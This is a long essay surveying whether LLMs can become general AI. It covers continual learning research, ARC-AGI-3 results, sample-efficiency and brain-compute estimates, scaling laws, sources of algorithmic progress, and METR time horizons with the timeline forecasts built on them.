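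Patel objects that some skills can't be written down. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel had spent over 100 hours building LLM tools for his podcast and rated them five out of ten. He still hired people for the same work because they improved with practice. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does.

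Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI replied that continual learning was a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers. According to the news site Transformer, he expected simply scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel's complaints individually. He suggested that Patel could start each session with examples of his past edits, and that a comment in the code could explain why an improvement should stay. He also argued that even the saxophone teacher in Patel's analogy would do better if he could send in exactly the same student as many times as he liked.

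These replies work well for the podcast example. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thought that ordinary fine-tuning and a bit of RL would probably solve Patel's editing problems. He thinks AI learning differs from human learning in degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and an AI could do the same through RL, though AIs are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn. The replies are less convincing for jobs in which even the expert can't explain what she has learned.

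In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) asks why AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser if an AI that can learn such things for itself is close. The question is reasonable, but companies also need something to sell in the meantime.

### Weights that change during use

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people assume. It relies mostly on two designs from Google researchers, Titans (2024) and Hope (2025). Titans adds a small memory network $M$ whose weights keep changing while the model reads. The model turns each piece of text into a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the memory should return the value when it receives the key:

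$$\ell_t = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2 \qquad S_t = \eta S_{t-1} - \theta \nabla \ell_t \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The error $\ell_t$ measures how surprising the text is. The gradient $\nabla\ell_t$ shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce that error, and $\theta$ sets the size of the change. The term with $\eta$ carries over part of the previous change, while $\alpha$ makes old memories fade. If the memory already returns the right value, the gradient is zero and the text adds nothing new. During ordinary training, the model learns what to store and how fast to forget.

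After fine-tuning, Titans was more than 90% accurate at combining facts scattered through a million tokens. Hope, which updates some parts of the network often and others rarely, did as well at 10 million. GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but it is an old baseline.

These tests mostly measure recall. A more relevant test had models learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in the context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its ability to translate Manchu after learning Kalamang. The researchers then added parts whose weights update at different speeds. With three update speeds, the model almost matched its scores from learning each language separately. This is good evidence that weight updates can reduce forgetting, though learning two languages requires far less retention than learning over years of work.

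The models were also small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Bing Liu, author of a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the researchers were probably just making the model forget a little less, and that people still had to prepare its data. Giving each user their own version of the weights also creates a business problem, because those users can't easily share a batch of computation.

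In 2026, the company Sakana AI trained a network that reads a document and almost instantly produces a LoRA addition from it. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, published the same year, Chan suggests that the context window could help with weight updates, because a model that has inferred its task from context can change its weights more selectively. Researchers who compared several methods that July found that none was best overall. Distillation kept old knowledge but was poor at replacing outdated facts. RL during use was best at replacing them, but noisy rewards disrupted it.

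At the start of 2026, no frontier model could update its weights during use. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution within the year, but Chan, speaking at a 2026 conference, still treated it as a future development. The large companies have shipped memory products, such as saved notes and compaction, but these do not change the weights.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

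Frozen models have nevertheless become very good at learning within a single task. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure this. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover by experiment what the actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions a person needs:

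$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. That baseline was originally the second-best player's action count, but one lucky run could distort it, so ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a baseline closer to typical play. The change makes a given score somewhat easier to reach.

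People have solved every game. In March, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. Scores then rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model saves. A "provider adapter" also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and shortens long histories.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
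|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the July scores. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself and explained the measurement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the December scores.

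ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. This is evidence against the idea that a model can't use new notes it has written. However, the games need only basic concepts, which any LLM already has from pretraining. They don't require learning a long series of new concepts that build on each other, as getting from matrices to eigenvectors does.

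Changing the harness doesn't change the weights, so GPT-6.2 Astra's extra 30 points came entirely from the information it could retain. This supports the view that better memory can provide much of the benefit of learning, but it also shows how much a model still loses when it has to rely on its own notes.

### What would close the gap

ARC-AGI-3 games are too short to show whether a model can keep improving for months. A better test would be Patel's own standard, an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. A company could compare that AI with a fresh copy of the same model that had only the company's ordinary documents. If the experienced one did much better on new work, kept its old skills and hadn't needed people to select its lessons, LLMs would be able to learn on the job well enough for most employers, whether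 the improvement was in the weights or in a very good set of notes.

Byrnes sets a higher standard. He imagines sealing off a data centre full of human-level geniuses for the equivalent of 100 years, and expects them to produce entirely new fields of science. The linear algebra experiment would be a practical first step toward testing LLMs against this standard. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, may also help, because it will include tasks that require new ideas.

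An LLM might pass such tests because engineers had added a program that keeps retraining it on its own discoveries. Byrnes's argument about imitation would still hold, since the added program would be doing the learning. But he would be wrong in his belief that LLMs working on their own can't invent useful concepts and train them into their weights.

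## How much data and computing each approach needs

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. On those figures, a model gets at least 50,000 times as much language as a person, and perhaps a million times as much.

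A learner that needs little data to reach a given level of skill has high sample efficiency. People's sample efficiency supports Byrnes's belief in an undiscovered design if it comes from a better learning algorithm, but much less if it comes from what they already know when they start a new task or from having far bigger networks in their brains.

### Counting what a child sees

LeCun answers that a count of words leaves out most of what a child learns from. By his figures, a small child has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly the size of all the text in a large LLM's training data. A rough check gives a similar number. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Two eyes see nearly the same scene, so together they might supply 12 million bits of distinct information.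 A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and there are eight bits in a byte:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{8} \approx 9\times10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

Byrnes accepts that vision dominates, and puts it at more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain. But he points out that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as everyone else except at tasks that require the missing senses. He adds that anyone who counts a child's visual data should also count the images companies use to train their models. Patel similarly points out that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language but are no less intelligent.

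This is a good reply to the count of bytes. It doesn't show that the senses are unimportant, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out at once what each action does. A modest amount of that kind of experience may be enough, but a learner that needs only a modest amount has high sample efficiency, which LeCun's comparison was supposed to explain away.

### Learning to drive

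A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel reckons that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training.

Defenders of deep learning say the comparison is still unfair, because the teenager spent those 16 years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and what signs mean, and the driving lessons are only fine-tuning. An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much such knowledge can matter. They disguised the cues in a simple platform game, for instance by drawing ladders and monsters as plain blocks. When the main cues were all hidden at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from less than two, and they explored almost at random. Most of the changes barely affected an RL agent playing a smaller version of the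 game, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders.

The defenders also blame the small size of the car's network, since smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same skill. Tesla's current computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as one weight, the driver's network is nearly 5,000 times larger than the car's.

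Byrnes agrees that 20 or 30 hours of lessons shouldn't be compared with all of Waymo's data. As a fairer test, he proposes giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of roaming through virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, a company would have used it instead of harder methods. One defender replied that such a system might not fit in a car's computer, and gave 60% odds that a hugely enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving is about 17,500 hours, well short of the time a teenager has been awake. Nobody has tried this, and the defender conceded that some ideas about learning a good world model are still missing.

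EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play per game. It did this by planning with its learned model and repeatedly reusing old experience. It did very poorly on games that need long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye compared with about 70,000 for people.

Byrnes thinks this kind of practice should be counted. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he says that number would still matter if all but 100 of them had taken place in the program's "head". A person replaying a memory isn't paying attention to the world, so replay uses up some of the limited hours people have for learning. His objection is fair for comparing learning algorithms, but it matters less to an engineer who has plenty of chips and few real examples.

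Prior knowledge also doesn't easily explain why LLMs learn new skills less efficiently than people after pretraining, when they have read most of the internet and should have the head start. Patel says that companies still hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, and that a model may make thousands of attempts at a problem a student would practise once or twice.

However, LLMs can learn quickly inside the context window, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The large gap that remains is in learning that changes the weights. Patel compares the models to a programmer who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming competent. Nobody would train a person this way, but it makes financial sense for a model because the company pays for each skill once and then uses it in billions of sessions.

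### Would a bigger network close the gap?

Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion weights, so the brain may have 20 or 30 times as many connections. Perhaps LLMs would learn as efficiently as people if they were as big. The usual way to estimate this is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

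$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term penalizes a network that is too small, and the third penalizes too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by fitting the formula to training runs. Their result changed how companies trained LLMs, which until then had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

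The computing for a training run is about $6ND$, so 1% more weights costs the same as 1% more data. A developer gets the lowest loss for the money when both purchases help equally, which happens when

$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The original fit had $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Suppose the data penalty is 0.17. The size penalty at the best balance is then $0.17 \times 0.28/0.34 = 0.14$. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty at all, so the data penalty could rise to 0.31 without making the total any worse. That is 1.82 times as high, and the amount of data could fall by a factor of

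$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Even an infinitely large network would therefore reduce a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000-fold. Patel, who rounds this reduction to tenfold, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the best result for a given amount of computing at a time when fresh text was plentiful, and nobody had tuned the method to get the most out of each word. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how developers should train a model if text is fixed and computing is unlimited. With the usual settings, larger networks and repeated passes through the data led to overfitting, in which a network fits its training text too closely and gets worse at predicting new text. The researchers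 fixed this largely by strengthening weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. The best setting was 30 times stronger than standard practice, and with it the loss kept falling as the network grew.

Other researchers have reduced the amount of text needed in different ways. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on moving patterns generated by simple random rules, and it then learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times as fast. Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write new documents related to those it already had. Training on the new documents gave up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that the researchers got from 20 times as much original text.

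None of these methods comes near a factor of 50,000, but they show that Chinchilla's factor of 8.5 can be exceeded. Several of them also use more computing in place of data, because the model has to be larger, write its own examples or train on the same ones repeatedly. Defenders of deep learning expect this to continue. They conclude that an AI with human sample efficiency would need more computing than today's models, and that training it would take at least 1,000 times as much computing as the best consumer chip could provide.

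Byrnes comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, based mainly on an estimate of how much computing the brain does rather than on sample efficiency. That estimate already covers whatever the brain does to get more out of each experience, including any replay or planning.

### The computing in a human lifetime

A common range for the brain is $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Twenty years is about $6.3\times10^8$ seconds, so growing up takes

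$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times 6.3\times10^{8} \approx 6\times10^{22} \text{ to } 6\times10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly 30 to 300 times the human estimate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI would need a thousandth of the computing that companies were using to train LLMs in 2022. If GPT-4 is the yardstick, that is about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a little below the bottom of the human range.

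He also guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough, even for training from scratch. The table shows how long each amount of computing would take on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022 that can do at most about $8.3\times10^{13}$ FLOP per second.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Time on one RTX 4090 at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | $2\times10^{22}$ | 8 years |
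| 20 years of a brain at $10^{14}$ FLOP per second | $6\times10^{22}$ | 24 years |
| 20 years of a brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second | $6\times10^{23}$ | 240 years |
| GPT-4 | $2\times10^{25}$ | 7,600 years |

Taken literally, this estimate means that training an AGI on a single card would be slow. But 30 cards could finish Byrnes's training run in about three months if the work divides well among them, and hardware on that scale would still be far too common for governments to track.

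### Where the brain estimates come from

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, looked for an amount of computing that would be enough to match the brain at any mental task. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when powerful AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts. He relied most on a count of signals. Neurons send each other electrical pulses called spikes, which pass through synapses, and a computer has to do some arithmetic for each one:

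$$\underbrace{10^{14}\text{–}10^{15}}_{\text{synapses}} \times \underbrace{0.1\text{–}1}_{\text{spikes per second}} \times \underbrace{1\text{–}100}_{\text{FLOP per spike}} = 10^{13}\text{–}10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

He thought the changes that store what the brain learns would probably fit in the same range, though he was less sure of this.

In another method, Carlsmith starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes a billion calculations a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations a second. But the retina does more than detect edges, and neural networks that predict its output in detail imply $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. Carlsmith also considered the brain's energy supply, which limits how much it can compute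 because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and looked briefly at how much information the brain's parts can send each other.

He judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$. These figures assume that the right software exists, which he warned could be very hard to create. The uncertainty is large enough to change the comparison with LLMs. A 20-year life takes $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP at the low end of his count of signals, which is a small fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4, and $6\times10^{25}$ at the high end, which is three times as much as GPT-4's training.

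Byrnes gets his lower figure by adjusting Carlsmith's count. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that the brain has closer to $10^{14}$ synapses than $10^{15}$ and that one FLOP per spike is plenty, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. He then divides this by perhaps 100, because engineers would write the brain's algorithm directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons that run it. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers instantly but would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

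The principle is sound, though Byrnes says he offers no justification for the factor of 100. He treats $10^{14}$ as a very conservative upper limit, and gave 75% odds that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. Those odds were for running a finished AGI a few years after people had learned how to build one. On training, he notes that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the comparable ratio for LLMs was several hundred million. Byrnes has no great explanation for the difference beyond saying that the algorithms are different.

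Memory may be a harder limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 GB of useful information across 100 trillion synapses, which would fit in the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090 graphics card. He raised the maximum to 100 GB in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks he had left enough slack for the change not to matter, but 100 GB would not fit on the card.

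A commenter made the more basic objection that a gaming card reaches $10^{14}$ FLOP per second only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, while most possible connections between neurons don't exist. A card that filled the gaps with zeros would need about $10^{17}$ FLOP per second to do the brain's work. It would also have to fetch each connection from memory, which by the commenter's figures would take about 100 cards. Byrnes replied that a much more compact program might do the same job. He compared GPT-3 with the roughly 10% of the cortex that handles language and abstract ideas. If one pass through GPT-3 and back is like one thought, GPT-3 uses about a tenth as much arithmetic per thought as that part of the cortex, so he sees no sign that the brain's less compact storage saves arithmetic.

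That answer depends on how much a pass through GPT-3 resembles a thought, which nobody knows how to measure. The comparison is also awkward for Byrnes because he thinks the brain learns very differently from an LLM. A compact network might be large enough to use knowledge but too small to acquire it. Byrnes later accepted part of this objection, writing that a learner may need spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case one turns out to be right. He expects this tracking to take up very little of the brain's activity.

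### How biological anchors fared

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain estimates in a 2020 forecast known as "biological anchors", which Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra took the computing a brain does each second, estimated the cost of training a neural network that does as much, and then allowed for better algorithms and cheaper chips. Byrnes multiplies the same starting figure by the length of a childhood. Cotra's main estimates are enormously larger than Byrnes's because they assume that the network would learn as inefficiently as other neural networks do.

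She averaged several estimates, because nobody knew which comparison was right. Some depended on whether the AI had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. The highest was all the computing done by animals' nervous systems throughout evolution, more than $10^{40}$ FLOP. Her central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was the 2050s.

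In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander checks Cotra's forecast against what happened. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when later estimates put the gain at 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to forecast that "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

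Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper, by Hernandez and Brown (2020), which found that matching AlexNet, an early program for recognising images, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. She lowered that rate of improvement because she thought a general AI would be harder to improve than an image classifier with a simple test. But progress has often turned out to be faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. She wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

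Alexander thinks the method did well apart from this, since correcting one or two numbers brings its forecast close to current ones. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the computing needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That verdict is premature, because nobody will know the true figure until somebody trains an AGI. For the same reason, Alexander can't claim much support for Cotra's anchors from the steady progress since 2020. Yudkowsky complained at the time that a new kind of AI would make the whole calculation irrelevant. If Byrnes is right that a lifetime's worth of computing is enough, companies passed the necessary amount years ago and lacked only the algorithm.

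### What has made LLMs more efficient

There is now good reason to think that much of the gain of 200% a year came from choosing better text rather than from finding better ways to learn. The gain is therefore weaker evidence that LLMs could approach human efficiency without a change of design.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of model recipe and training text, using one published recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe here means the network's design, the procedure for adjusting its weights and all the settings. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, and calculated how much less computing each newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one.

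At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0 over the whole period, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. The oldest data were web pages that Reddit users had liked. The newest came from a scrape of the whole internet, filtered by a program trained to recognise text that improves a model. When Patel and Han changed recipe and data together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so each improvement seems to save less computing when combined with the other.

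These runs were two million times smaller than GPT-4's. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less in a big network because it has room for both mediocre and good text. They also think their test undervalues the recipes, many of which were designed to keep very large training runs from breaking down. The experiment leaves out RL and data written by experts, and its questions suited ordinary English web text. One collection full of scientific papers, code and legal opinions scored worse than the Reddit pages it was meant to improve on. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore a poor guide to the frontier, but it does show that a large measured gain in "algorithms" can come mostly from better training data.

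Millidge had already argued for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he saw signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more. He counted RL as only partly an example, because it began to work once better data had made models good enough to earn some reward.

An essay from Epoch AI estimates that software, meaning data and algorithms together, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The essay finds such rates puzzling because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet at tenfold a year the newer one should be a million times more efficient. Possible explanations are better data and that some inventions become more valuable as training runs get bigger.

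Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. At $10^{15}$ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing to do as well, and at $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP it needed 26 times as much. If the trend continues to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the transformer's advantage is more than 20,000-fold, but that figure is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP. Most of the advantage comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and data that the Chinchilla paper introduced.

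Byrnes emphasizes this result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If developers had adopted transformers in 2018 and afterward changed only the size of their training runs, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing, and measurements would have shown steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself since 2018, apart from the transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The largest he lists is a two- to threefold gain from the mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the network.

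Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some of it twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and, because they are hard to connect, use only 40% of their capacity instead of 60%. If its engineers then get the figure back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who assumed 60% use when counting the new chips has already included that gain. Byrnes admits that he feels odd correcting Amodei, since he himself has no experience training LLMs.

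He tests his account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of training. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes divides the saving like this:

$$\underbrace{6}_{\text{cheaper chips}} \times \underbrace{5}_{\text{learning algorithm}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{engineering}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{better data}} = 600$$

He chose the last three factors to fit the total, so this shows only that his account is possible. In his account, as in Patel and Han's, data contributed more than the learning algorithm.

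Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance among the leading ones. Using more compute usually means training a larger network on more data, so this result is consistent with data being important too. It also suggests that no leading company has a secret algorithm that lets it match its rivals with far less compute.

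Byrnes takes this history to suggest that researchers fairly quickly get close to the best a given design can do, and that only a new design brings a very large gain. The transformer is his best precedent, but its advantage over the LSTM was small in small training runs and grew with scale. For his argument to hold, the transformer's successor would need an advantage that is already enormous on a few gaming graphics cards.

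## Forecasting when general AI arrives under each assumption

A forecaster who thinks LLMs will become AGI can measure how fast they are improving and estimate how far they still have to go. Nobody can measure the progress of a design that doesn't exist yet, so forecasts of a new design have to rely on how often similar discoveries happen. Anyone who is unsure whether LLMs will be enough needs both kinds of forecast.

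### Measuring ability in hours of work

Many trend forecasts start from the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks against the clock. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. A curve of this kind is

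$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. With a horizon of eight hours and $\beta = 1$, the chance for a two-hour task is 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

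According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is nine doublings from four hours. Models would reach year-long tasks in early 2029 if each doubling took four months, or in the second half of 2030 if each took six.

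METR's test can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has since used Anthropic's internal scores to estimate that the best models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

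Horizons are also hard to interpret outside the test. METR's human testers are skilled but new to each task, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. The original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

Naam compares the trend with records OpenAI and Google have published of how their staff use AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from general benchmark scores would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's use of outsiders could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

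A constant gap would only push the forecast date back. Even a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at METR's pace. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. Five months of data from one company isn't conclusive, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at the research group Epoch AI. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

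### From task length to a date

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sets this threshold in effective compute, the measure Cotra used for biological anchors. Its model first estimated how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

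If an automated coder needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's models, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would arrive in three years. But if AI doubled the pace of progress after the first year, effective compute would then grow a hundredfold a year, and the automated coder would arrive after two years instead of three. This kind of feedback makes the project's forecasts very sensitive to evidence about how much AI already helps with AI research.

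In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to set the requirement. It isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

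Some forecasters prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extrapolate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5. Three doublings raise it to 4, which means engineers work five times as fast as they would without AI. This method measures real work, though much of the evidence comes from engineers' guesses about how much faster AI makes them.

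The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. At the end of 2025, its revised model put automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little.

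### The November update

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

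Within a week, the AI Futures Project had rewritten its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or roughly 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher standard than AGI. They estimated the date of the AI researcher in several ways.

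| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| AI's boost to software research for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| How much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
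| Speed-ups that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use the same few facts about Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from a doubtful procedure. The forecasters ran their August model many times and kept the rare runs that matched METR's estimate. Under that model, the estimate had a probability of less than 4%, so the model itself may be wrong, and the matching runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

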